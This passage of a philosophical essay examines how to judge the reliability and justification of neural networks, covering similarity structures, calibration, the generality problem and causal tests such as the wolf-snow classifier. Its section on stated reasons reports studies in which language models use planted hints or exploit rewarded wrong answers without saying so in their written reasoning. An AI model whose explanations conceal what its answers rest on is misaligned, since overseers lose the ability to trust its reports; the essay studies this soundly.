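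The first network trained on 44 randomly chosen faces and was tested on the other 45. The second did the reverse. Both classified about 89 percent of the unseen faces correctly. The researchers compared the networks' similarity structures using cluster plots, made by pairing each face with its nearest neighbour, averaging each pair, pairing the averages, and so on. The plots overlapped in places but differed in important ways. Two more networks trained on all 89 faces from different random starting weights. Both classified every face correctly, but their plots still differed.

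Networks with equally good results can have different theories by Churchland's standard. Guarini and colleagues infer that two inconsistent theories could be equally successful, even though they can't both be true. They suspect Churchland might accept this.

Their main objection concerns reliability. If we say that two-year-old Jasmine can tell boys from girls by their faces, we mean that she does it well and that we can count on her to do it. We don't need to know the distances in her head. Likewise, we would judge a network's reliability by its results, before looking at its hidden units. Churchland might reply that two networks with perfect results could still differ in representational success. But they would be equally reliable at telling male faces from female ones, so representational success could not define reliability.

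The cluster plots are only moderate evidence. A small change in distance can alter which faces pair up first, which then affects every later pairing, so two plots can look quite different even when most of the underlying distances are similar. Guarini and colleagues don't report how large the difference is. Their argument about Jasmine seems right, though, and doesn't depend on the plots.

It would also be surprising if the networks had agreed. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error in one output, so any arrangement that separates male from female faces will do, however far apart two women's faces lie. If Churchland counted only the distances relevant to the task, they would show only whether each face is on the correct side of a boundary, because the task has two possible answers, and the score of 89 percent already measures that.

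Distances could still explain a network's reliability even if they don't define it. This explanation works well for the street map, which is reliable because it preserves one particular set of distances. A driver whose map puts an exit 10 kilometres away will miss it if it is 100 metres away. According to Guarini and colleagues, several sets of similarities might serve equally well for faces, and the most one can say is that the network captured one of them. Networks that represent physical space are closer to the street map. *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* describes a network that learns the spatial structure of a simple world, and asks how one could determine that its spatial representations have become more objective. An evaluator can at least measure the real distances in such a world.

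### Choosing a measure of distance

Even the distances inside the network depend on how one measures them. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and three faces produce these patterns:

| Face | Pattern | Straight-line distance from Ann | City-block distance from Ann |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Carol | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.8 |

City-block distance adds up the differences along each axis, like the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets. Ann's nearest neighbour is Beth by the first measure and Carol by the second. Guarini and colleagues say that Churchland appears to assume straight-line distance, and that without a preferred measure it isn't clear what it means to preserve similarity.

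One could choose the similarity measure that best fits how the next layer uses the pattern. In the face networks, the next layer is a single output unit, which responds only to a weighted sum of the hidden activations. By that measure, two faces are similar if the network gives them similar outputs, so evaluating the representation again gives the same result as evaluating the network's performance. It is also unclear how to measure similarity between the faces themselves, because they can resemble each other in age, shape or expression, and nothing about faces determines how much each should count.

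### Comparing the similarity structures of networks

An evaluator who has chosen a measure can compare the whole similarity structures of two networks with a method that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published in 2000. The evaluator runs the same inputs through both networks, calculates the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. The method doesn't compare individual units, so the networks can have different numbers of them.

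Suppose Network A has two hidden units and produces (0.1, 0.1) for red, (0.1, 0.3) for orange and (0.9, 0.1) for blue. Network B has three hidden units and produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) for the same colors in the same order. The two sets of patterns look unrelated. The table shows the straight-line distances between the patterns within each network, and includes a Network C that places orange next to blue.

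| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and orange | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Red and blue | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Orange and blue | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Every distance in B is half the corresponding distance in A, so their correlation is 1 and they have the same similarity structure. The correlation between A and C is −0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real comparison, but 89 faces would give 3,916 pairs. The same calculation can test representational success if one of the lists contains measurements of the world.

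Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended this method and applied it to a much broader range of networks than earlier philosophers had examined. In networks that categorised faces, the relations between categories varied from one network to another and sometimes seemed artificial, which supports Guarini and colleagues. But networks that categorised colours developed consistent structures that matched the relations between colours in human judgement. Townsend takes this as evidence that networks represent things by resembling their structure.

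The difference between faces and colours makes sense, since people largely agree on which colours are alike. But success with colours was measured against human judgement. Two surfaces can look the same colour while reflecting quite different mixtures of wavelengths, so a network that matches our judgements of colour may not match physical similarities between surfaces. The evaluator has to say which similarities the network should match, and human judgement is a good standard if the network's job is to sort colours as people do.

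### Whether large networks share one structure

If independently trained networks all arrived at the same similarity structure, that structure would be a natural candidate for the preferred one. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024, calling it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) summarises the idea this way: networks become more similar as they grow, even if some process images and others text, which suggests they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

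Gröger and colleagues found that network size distorts similarity measurements. Wider layers raise the scores of many global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of points. If two networks' activations were independent random numbers, one common measure would give them a similarity of about 0.09 with 100 units each and 1,000 inputs, and about 0.5 with 1,000 units each. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 chances at a high score, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

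To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that, for example, the pattern for a picture of a dog was matched with the pattern for a caption about a boat. They repeated this many times to find the scores that chance alone would produce, including the best score over all layers. They then set scores below a threshold based on these results to 0 and rescaled higher scores so that the maximum stayed at 1.

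After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, but more of it remained in a local measure. This measure lists each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many they share. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, chance agreement is only 1 percent, however wide the networks are. Image and text networks still agreed significantly on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on neighbourhoods rather than on a whole geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between a network's performance and its similarity to other networks had appeared only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

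This is still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the local and global measures in earlier comparisons differed in more than scale, because the local ones compared relations (which points are close to which) and the global ones compared exact geometry. With a global measure of relations, which tracks how separate groups of points merge as more distant points are linked, agreement survived the correction and generally increased with the networks' capability. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that this kind of global measure mostly reflects agreement on each input's single nearest neighbour. The remaining agreement was above chance but was not shown to grow with network size.

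Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, and the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

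This is weak support for a preferred structure. Networks trained on similar data can agree because of that shared data, so even perfect agreement would not show that their distances match the structure of the world. The best-supported kind of agreement is also weaker than Churchland needs. It covers which representations are near each other, not how far apart they are, and even nearness can depend on the measure, as it did for Ann's nearest neighbour.

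### Scoring performance instead

The second option avoids these problems by ignoring the network's internals. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, introduces reliability with a vending machine, which is reliable if it usually delivers the item that the customer selected. Reliabilists apply the same idea to belief by treating truth as a belief's way of succeeding. Goldman's ratio is then a special case of a more general one:

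reliability = correct outputs ÷ all outputs, over a stated range of cases

The task determines whether the face network's output of 0.93 is correct, even though that output isn't a sentence. The swimming dog succeeds if it stays afloat. The standard of correctness comes from the evaluator or the task, so this option measures how well the network serves a purpose and may not measure anything the network itself represents.

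A score is better evidence of accuracy on new faces when the test is large and uses faces the network wasn't trained on. A result of about 89 percent on 45 faces presumably means that 40 were correct. If those 45 were a random sample of the faces we care about, Wilson's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 77 to 95 percent. With 400 correct out of 450, the interval would be about 86 to 91 percent. So the equal scores of the two face networks don't show that they are equally reliable, since one could be noticeably better on a larger set of faces. The perfect scores of the other two networks are even weaker evidence of accuracy on new faces, because those networks were tested on the same faces used to train them.

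An evaluator should also compare the score with a trivial strategy's score. If 80 percent of the test faces were male, a network that always answered "male" would score 80 percent without distinguishing any faces.

### Calibration

Counting outputs above 0.5 as "male" treats an output of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. If the outputs are supposed to be probabilities, an evaluator can check whether they deserve to be taken as such. A network is calibrated if, among the cases where its confidence is 70 percent, it is right about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other levels of confidence. A common way to measure departures from this is to group the cases by confidence and calculate

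calibration error = sum over the groups of (share of cases in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

The vertical bars mean that gaps in either direction count as positive. Suppose a network classifies 100 faces:

| Average confidence | Faces | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The network's overall reliability is 74 percent, but the table is more useful because it shows that users can rely fairly well on the network's confident answers, while its other answers are about as reliable as coin tosses.

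Calibration can't replace reliability, because a network can have either one without the other. A network that gives every face a 50 percent chance of being male is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half male, but useless for telling male faces from female ones. A network that is right 90 percent of the time but always reports a confidence of 0.6 has a calibration error of 0.3.

### Which process and which cases

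Suppose a network identifies animals in pictures from a wildlife camera. It is right about 95 percent of 900 daylight pictures and 40 percent of 100 night pictures, so its overall accuracy is 89.5 percent. If half the pictures had been taken at night, the same network would have scored 67.5 percent. When it identifies a fox at midnight, it is unclear which of these percentages measures the reliability of the process that produced the answer.

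Epistemologists call this the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that any episode of belief formation belongs to endlessly many types, which vary widely in reliability. In an example that Beddor adapts from them, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near her house. Her process counts as perception, vision, vision in good light and vision on a Tuesday afternoon. Unless reliabilists can say which type matters, their theory doesn't tell us how justified her belief is. They may also be tempted to decide first whether the belief is justified and then choose a type whose reliability fits that verdict.

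Calibration has the same problem. If the wildlife network assigned a confidence of 0.895 to every picture, its calibration error over all 1,000 would be 0, but it would be slightly underconfident by day and badly overconfident at night.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons separates the question of which process produced a belief from that of which environment to test that process in. Reliabilists disagree about the environment. Some choose the one where the process operates, some choose the one it was designed for, and others favor different options. If the designers of the wildlife network had only daytime use in mind, its reliability would be 95 percent in the environment it was designed for and lower wherever people also run it at night. An evaluator can report both figures as long as the report states the conditions each one covers.

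Some philosophers rely on common sense to identify the process that formed a belief. Beddor describes an experiment in which Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants used the same verb. This suggests that people classify ways of forming beliefs at similar levels of generality, but they have no settled vocabulary for the processes inside a neural network.

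James Beebe's answer is to start with processes that solve the same kind of problem with the same algorithm and cognitive architecture, then take the broadest group that no further factor would divide into parts with different success rates. In the wildlife example, light divides the pictures into groups with success rates of 95 and 40 percent, so the 89.5 percent figure describes too broad a group. If the day of the week makes no difference to these rates, it should not be used to divide the pictures further.

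*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) argues that such a rule either gives no definite result or makes reliability collapse into truth. The collapse could happen because some complicated enough description of the pixels will fit all 855 correctly identified daylight pictures and none of the 45 others. If that description counts as a factor, the network is either always right or always wrong within each group, so it counts as reliable exactly when it is right. Avoiding this requires a rule about which factors count.

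Lyons takes that rule from psychology. He distinguishes processes by their algorithm and its parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a large table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught in school are different algorithms for multiplication, even though they give the same answers. Poor light can make a visual belief less justified than it would be in daylight, even if the algorithm is the same, because light affects parameters such as the contrast of the retinal image. The day of the week isn't a parameter for human vision. On this account, the figure for the midnight fox is 40 percent, or the figure for a still narrower process, and 89.5 percent describes a mixture of processes.

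### One set of weights for every task

A distributed network may identify dogs, cats and bagels with the same weights, leaving the evaluator no separate component to test for each task. This seems to make the generality problem worse. If we follow Lyons and describe the algorithm completely, down to the steps that the hardware performs directly, every answer comes from the same routine of multiplying, adding and adjusting, so everything the network does would be a single process. But different inputs activate the units to different degrees, and if we count every different path through the network as a different process, there are almost as many processes as inputs.

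Psychologists face a similar choice and settle on something in between. According to Lyons, they have evidence that people recognise faces by a different process from other objects, but none of them thinks male and female faces need separate processes. An evaluator could look for similar divisions in a network by disabling some of its units. If this ruined its performance on dogs but left its performance on bagels intact, there would be some reason to treat recognising dogs and recognising bagels as separate processes, despite the shared weights. Without such evidence, an algorithm-based answer is less definite for networks than for people.

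In another respect, fixed weights make the evaluator's job easier. Hatfield argued against Goldman that learned methods were the proper thing to assess, because people have to learn the concepts they use to recognise things. A trained network is such a method. Whatever it has in place of concepts is already in its weights, and an evaluator can run exactly the same network on every test case. Some of the factors that complicate human cases, such as mood and drunkenness, have no counterpart in the network. If it also keeps no activity from earlier inputs and involves no randomness, any difference in its processing between cases must come from the input. The evaluator can gradually darken or blur the same picture and see where the answers begin to fail.

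The result would be a reliability figure for each set of conditions, with less evidence for each figure as the conditions get narrower. The 40 correct answers out of 100 night pictures give a 95 percent interval of about 31 to 50 percent. If only 10 of those pictures show rain and the network gets 4 right, the interval for rainy nights is about 17 to 69 percent. Until there are more pictures of rainy nights, an evaluator judging the answer about one fox on a rainy night may therefore have to use the figure for all night pictures, even if rain affects the processing.

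## Finding out what the information rests on

A network could correctly label most pictures in a set as "wolf" or "husky" by checking for snow, if most of the wolves stand in snow and most of the huskies don't. Its score would fairly measure its reliability on pictures like these. But anyone who learned how it worked would hesitate to trust it with the next picture, and some epistemologists would say its correct answers were never justified.

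They disagree about what is missing, so they would also send the evaluator to look for different things.

### What each theory asks the evaluator to find

According to the access view, usually classed as a form of internalism, a belief is justified only if the believer can become aware of what supports it. Someone evaluating a person's belief would ask for the person's reasons and judge the answer.

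Evidentialists such as Conee and Feldman ask whether a belief fits the believer's evidence and whether the believer based it on that evidence. Lyons explains in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability* that evidence in their sense consists of mental states on which someone could base a belief, mainly other beliefs and experiences. A juror might hear overwhelming evidence of guilt but convict because she dislikes the defendant's tattoo. She has good evidence for her verdict, but she didn't base her verdict on it. If she defended her vote by citing the defendant's fingerprints, everything she said could be true without explaining why she voted that way.

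A pure reliabilist needs neither the speech nor the fingerprints, only a process that usually produces true beliefs.

| View | What would justify the belief | What to look for in a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Reasons the believer can bring to mind | Something the network can report about its own answer |
| Evidential | Supporting information that actually produced the belief | The input or stored information that the answer depends on |
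| Reliabilist | A process that usually produces true beliefs | The success rate over a stated range of cases |

Goldman later combined the last two. On the account that Lyons discusses, evidence justifies a belief if it objectively supports the belief and a reliable process leads from the evidence to the belief. Suppose Shirley and Madeleine both believe a hypothesis on the basis of the same strong evidence, but Madeleine is skilled at weighing evidence and Shirley is guessing. Only Madeleine's belief is justified on this account.

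Goldman also allows support to vary with the believer and the environment. On this view, snow is evidence of a wolf in a collection of photographs where wolves and snow go together. It is still a bad basis for identifying wolves, because it stops being evidence once the photographs include huskies in snow.

Lyons thinks reliabilism needs a stronger requirement. He imagines Sarah, who knows that Sacagawea joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old child in August 1805. Most people could work out that the child was born around February, and that Sacagawea was therefore about six months pregnant when she joined. Sarah reaches the same conclusion by the same steps, but unconsciously, because surgeons secretly gave her the ability last night. She has no beliefs about when the child was born or how long a pregnancy lasts. Her process is as reliable as anyone's,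 yet Lyons judges her belief unjustified.

Lyons concludes that some beliefs need support from other beliefs, and that an experience cannot take their place. In a standard example, a man called Truetemp has an implant he doesn't know about that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Lyons adds a sound in Truetemp's head whose pitch rises and falls with the temperature. The sound doesn't seem to justify his temperature beliefs, but they would be justified if he had good reason to believe that the pitch tracked the temperature.

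A network that gets from question to answer through its hidden layers resembles Sarah, since it may have no beliefs about the steps in between. But Lyons allows that a different kind of thinker could see in a single step that Sacagawea was pregnant and be justified in believing it. His intuitions concern normal humans, and it is hard to say what is normal for a network. In addition, his requirement applies only if the network has beliefs that could support one another.

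### Brandom's argument about reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom accepts part of reliabilism. His example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately but, as philosophers tell the story, cannot say how. If the chicken-sexer correctly believes that a chick is male, Brandom is willing to call this knowledge, even though the chicken-sexer can offer no reasons for the belief.

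However, he denies that reliability could be all there is to knowledge. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things might be as reliable as a person who says "That's red". The person also knows that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that strange lighting would be a reason for doubt. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe that something is red, one has to understand the claim.
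2. Understanding a claim involves knowing what follows from it and what would count for or against it.
3. A reliable response doesn't supply that understanding.
4. So a reliable response from something with no grasp of reasons isn't a belief, and therefore isn't knowledge.

The chicken-sexer counts as knowing because he can give and assess reasons on other subjects. On Brandom's view, knowledge without reasons is possible in some cases but not in all, because creatures that could never regard themselves or each other as reliable would be more like thermometers than believers.

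A reliabilist can accept all of this as a theory of belief and deny that it bears on justification. Goldman's ratio counts only beliefs, so it already excludes the parrot's squawks. Once the chicken-sexer has a belief, his reliability can justify it. Many reliabilists would also resist the second step, because a dog seems to know that its owner is at the door without being able to assess reasons.

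Brandom separately objects that objective probabilities don't provide a stable way to determine whether someone knows something, a complaint related to the generality problem. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't undermine an account of non-inferential knowledge based on conditional probabilities. On that account, knowledge depends on whether a belief tracks the truth, which roughly means that the person is likely to hold it if it is true and unlikely to hold it if it is false. The reply defends reliability as a measure but leaves open whether the thing being measured understands anything.

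Brandom's second step lets an evaluator check which inferences a network draws from its output. The face network draws none from "male", and nothing else it does could count against that output, so it is close to the parrot. A language model that has described something as red will usually answer "no" if asked whether it is green. People dispute whether such inferences amount to a grasp of reasons, but an evaluator can at least examine them.

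### Information that works without being represented

If people needed to represent all their reasons in order to be justified, they might have very few justified beliefs. David Henderson and Terence Horgan defend a view they call iceberg epistemology, on which most of what supports a belief stays below the surface. In Horgan's summary, the basis of a justified belief often includes background information with four features:

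1. It helps to support the belief as evidence, in combination with other information.
2. It is implicit in the standing structure of the person's cognitive system.
3. The person doesn't explicitly represent it while forming the belief.
4. It is still part of the causal explanation of why the belief formed.

Horgan and John Tienson call this information morphological content. Unlike an ordinary stored memory, it affects thinking without coming to mind. In a neural network, the weights are the natural place for it, and Horgan relies heavily on network models to explain how it could work.

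Potrč (2023), in *Barvna osvetlitev* ("Chromatic Illumination"), uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a midnight snack. Someone making a ham sandwich and getting a beer has to take account of a great many facts, such as that the ham will stay where they put it and that the beer needs a glass, but thinks about almost none of them. Jokes rely on background knowledge in the same way. Viewers laugh at once at a picture of a knife with nothing but corkscrews, captioned "French army knife", without listing what they know about Swiss army knives, wine and prejudices about the French.

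The main argument for morphological content comes from the frame problem, which arose in artificial intelligence. When something changes, a reasoner has to work out which of its beliefs are affected without going through all of them. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Almost any piece of background information can turn out to be relevant to a new belief, depending on what else the person knows.
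2. So there is no short list of relevant items that the person could prepare in advance.
3. Retrieving and comparing everything explicitly would take far too long.
4. People often form sensible beliefs quickly anyway.
5. So they must be using much of their background information without representing it.

The third step is easy to illustrate. Someone with 100,000 background beliefs has about five billion pairs to check. At a thousand pairs per second, checking each once would take about 58 days and would still miss evidence that only matters in combinations of three or more.

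The argument shows fairly convincingly that people don't search everything, but it is less clear that the rest must be morphological. People could retrieve a few likely candidates explicitly and miss the others, which would also explain why they so often overlook something relevant. Horgan's conclusion therefore depends on how well people take account of everything they know. Their performance with jokes and sandwiches suggests they do this quite well in familiar situations.

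If Henderson and Horgan are right, an evaluator who judges only the reasons a person can state will misjudge many beliefs. A belief may seem to rest on a few claims that the person takes for granted, while its full support may be closer to the web of mutual support that coherentists describe. *Evidentially embedded epistemic entitlement* (2020) suggests that even beliefs that seem to be justified by default, without help from other beliefs, may be supported by evidence below the level of belief. Lyons, by contrast, counts only beliefs as evidence. The two views could lead to different verdicts about Sarah if the surgeons had built facts about pregnancy into her brain's standing structure, although Henderson and Horgan could also deny that information planted overnight is properly hers.

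Horgan and Potrč also try to reconcile morphological content with the view that justification depends on conscious experience. They compare conscious thought to a painted café scene lit by lamps outside the frame. Like the lamps, background information changes how the scene looks without being part of it. This suggestion is hard to apply to a network because it relies on what the believer experiences.

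Henderson and Horgan also value robust reliability, meaning reliability across a wide range of "epistemically relevant possible worlds" and not just in the actual one. This is meant to explain how reliability is connected to the ideal of truth, but it has met a more direct objection, that their examples give no intelligible account of which worlds are relevant. If worlds run by a deceiving demon count, hardly any process is robust, and if only worlds much like ours count, robustness adds little to ordinary reliability. An evaluator of a network can avoid the problem by listing the changes that matter, such as winter pictures of huskies, and testing each one, though the list will still reflect the evaluator's own view of what is relevant.

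Morphological content also creates a practical problem, because an evaluator can't tell background knowledge from prejudice without knowing what the hidden information is. A prejudice can be built into the weights and affect an answer without ever being represented. It then has three of Horgan's four features and lacks only the first, because it doesn't support the answer.

### Reading a network's transitions as inferences

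In *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, Gärdenfors proposes treating a neural network's change from an input to a settled pattern as a defeasible inference, one that further information can overturn. Logicians call such inferences nonmonotonic. For example, most people infer from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

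In this proposal, a piece of information is an activation pattern. A network accepts it if every unit is at least as active as the pattern requires. Combining two pieces of information means taking the higher value for each unit. The network infers B from A if it settles into a state where it accepts B while the units in A are held at their values.

The following example adds labels and numbers to a four-unit example from Gärdenfors. Unit 1 stands for feathers, unit 2 for wings, unit 3 for flight and unit 4 for the look of a penguin. A unit that isn't part of the input becomes active if the total signal it receives is above 0.3. The link between wings and flight has a weight of 0.5, and the link between flight and the penguin look has a weight of −0.8.

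| Input | Pattern held fixed | Total input to unit 3 | Settled pattern | Accepts "winged flier" (0 1 1 0)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 | 1 1 1 0 | yes |
| Bird that looks like a penguin | 1 1 0 1 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 1 1 0 1 | no |

With only the first input, the network's output indicates that the animal flies. Adding the second input removes that output. No activation pattern in the network represents the general claim that penguins don't fly. That information is in the weight of −0.8, so it is a small example of morphological content. One can find it by comparing the two inputs.

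This reading also provides some consistency checks. For example, if A leads to both B and C, then A together with B should still lead to C. A network that fails this check loses conclusion C when B is added to the input, even though it had already inferred B from A. Gärdenfors thinks almost all networks covered by the definition pass, but he constructs one that fails. The definition applies only to networks that settle into a stable state, as many networks whose connections have equal weights in both directions do. Most language models run in one direction, from earlier layers to later ones, so the idea would need some adjustment to apply to them.

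A network that draws inferences in this sense can still draw bad ones. If the trainer had mixed up the labels, the weight of −0.8 might connect flight with robins, and the transitions would satisfy the same rules. The proposal partly meets Brandom's demand for states that have consequences. An evaluator can use it to identify what the network infers from what, but whether those inferences are good depends on facts about birds.

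### Asking for reasons in words

A language model's stated reasons may not be what its answer rests on, just as the juror's speech about fingerprints may not give the real basis for the verdict. This applies whether an evaluator asks for the reasons or the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do.

People are unreliable about this too. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When they explained their choice, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

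Researchers test models in a similar way by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then put a sentence in front of the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is some other option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor:

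rate of mention = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Some models change their answers between attempts even without a hint, so the rate at which their explanations mention the hint needs to be corrected. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 45 of those 200 explanations mention the hint, a rate of 22.5 percent. If 20 of the switches would have happened without the hint, and none of those 20 explanations mention it, the rate among the remaining 180 is 25 percent.

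Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran tests of this kind at the AI company Anthropic with six types of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a planted wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

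Later measurements vary widely with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A helpful hint can produce a correct answer on a basis that the model doesn't disclose and that an accuracy test wouldn't reveal. A charitable explanation is that a helpful hint agrees with the model's own working, so there is nothing to discuss. To support this explanation, researchers would have to show, for each puzzle, that the model could have solved it without the hint.

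Which text the evaluator reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword analysis in which models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of their preliminary reasoning, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. An evaluator who saw only the answers would miss most of these acknowledgements. But the preliminary reasoning can also mislead. The same paper cites 2026 research that used probes and found that models sometimes settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

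All these figures need careful reading, because mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. A model can mention the professor and still solve the problem independently. It can also leave the professor out but honestly describe the considerations that the hint led it to, which makes its explanation incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, since human explanations don't list every cause either. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the answer rests on the professor's authority needs that particular cause, and a low rate of mention shows that reading the explanation is a poor way to find it.

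One can also test whether a model's answer rests partly on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the models answer. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the text probably didn't produce it. They found that answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

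Even a model with no tendency to omit anything could report only what it can put into words. Much of its processing happens between words, and it can take several steps of reasoning in its layers before it produces a single token.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path through the network estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the model hadn't used that method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add in some other way.

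Other researchers remove the words from a model's reasoning. Normally a model turns its last activation pattern into a token and reads that token as input for the next step. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model feeds the pattern itself back in, so it can take several steps before it writes anything. They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On questions that required searching through a made-up network of categories, GPT-2 answered 97.0 percent correctly, compared with 77.5 percent when it reasoned in words. On school mathematics it did worse, with 34.1 percent compared with 42.9 percent.

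The result may be good because a pattern can keep several lines of search open, while a written step has to commit to one. An evaluator faces the same problem as with the locked house, here with a pattern that can hold several claims at once. There is no transcript to check for faithfulness, so the access view cannot be applied unless the model can describe its patterns afterwards.

Some models can report their own internal states to a limited extent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he had planted the state, he could check the report against it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the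 time under the best conditions. This is evidence that a report can sometimes depend on the internal state it describes. But the model failed to report most of the planted concepts, so a missing report is only weak evidence that a state is absent.

### Removing the suspected basis

Nisbett and Wilson learned about the effect of position by comparing the choices for different positions, not from what the shoppers told them. An evaluator can do the same with a network by changing the suspected basis for an answer, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the answer changes.

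Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained the wolf classifier on 20 pictures, deliberately choosing wolves with snow in the background and huskies without. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

A small formula shows how a causal test would detect this. Let snow be 1 if the picture contains snow and 0 otherwise, and let muzzle be 1 if the animal has a wolf's muzzle. The classifier answers "wolf" if the following score is positive:

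score = 2 × snow + 0.5 × muzzle − 1

| Picture | Score | Answer | Score with the snow switched | Answer with the snow switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf in snow | 1.5 | wolf | −0.5 | husky |
| Wolf on grass | −0.5 | husky | 1.5 | wolf |
| Husky in snow | 1.0 | wolf | −1.0 | husky |
| Husky on grass | −1.0 | husky | 1.0 | wolf |

Switching the snow changes every answer, while switching the muzzle changes the score by only 0.5 and never changes the answer. The classifier would therefore still label a wolf in snow "wolf" if it had a husky's muzzle. Its accuracy is the share of pictures that show either a wolf in snow or a husky without snow.

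Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice. They showed ten pictures, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was right about eight pictures and wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers then showed the same pictures with an explanation, which displayed only the parts of each picture that mattered most to the answer.

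| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible basis | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than half of these students had missed the snow, although both mistakes pointed to it. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A second look alone seems unlikely to have raised the number who noticed the snow from 12 to 25.

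The explanations came from a method called LIME, which is itself a causal test. It divides a picture into patches, greys out many combinations of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple formula, much like the one above, to predict the output based on which patches are visible. The formula applies only to variations on that one picture. It can also mislead, because a picture with greyed-out patches is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may react to the grey itself.

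Removing one thing at a time can miss a basis when another one supports the same answer, as with Clouseau's beliefs about the train and the hotel. Suppose the classifier also adds 2 for pine trees, and a wolf stands in snow among pines. Its score is 3.5. Removing either the snow or the trees leaves 1.5, so the answer remains "wolf" and neither seems to matter. Removing both lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the answer. An evaluator who suspects several cues should also remove them in combination, though the number of combinations doubles with every added cue.

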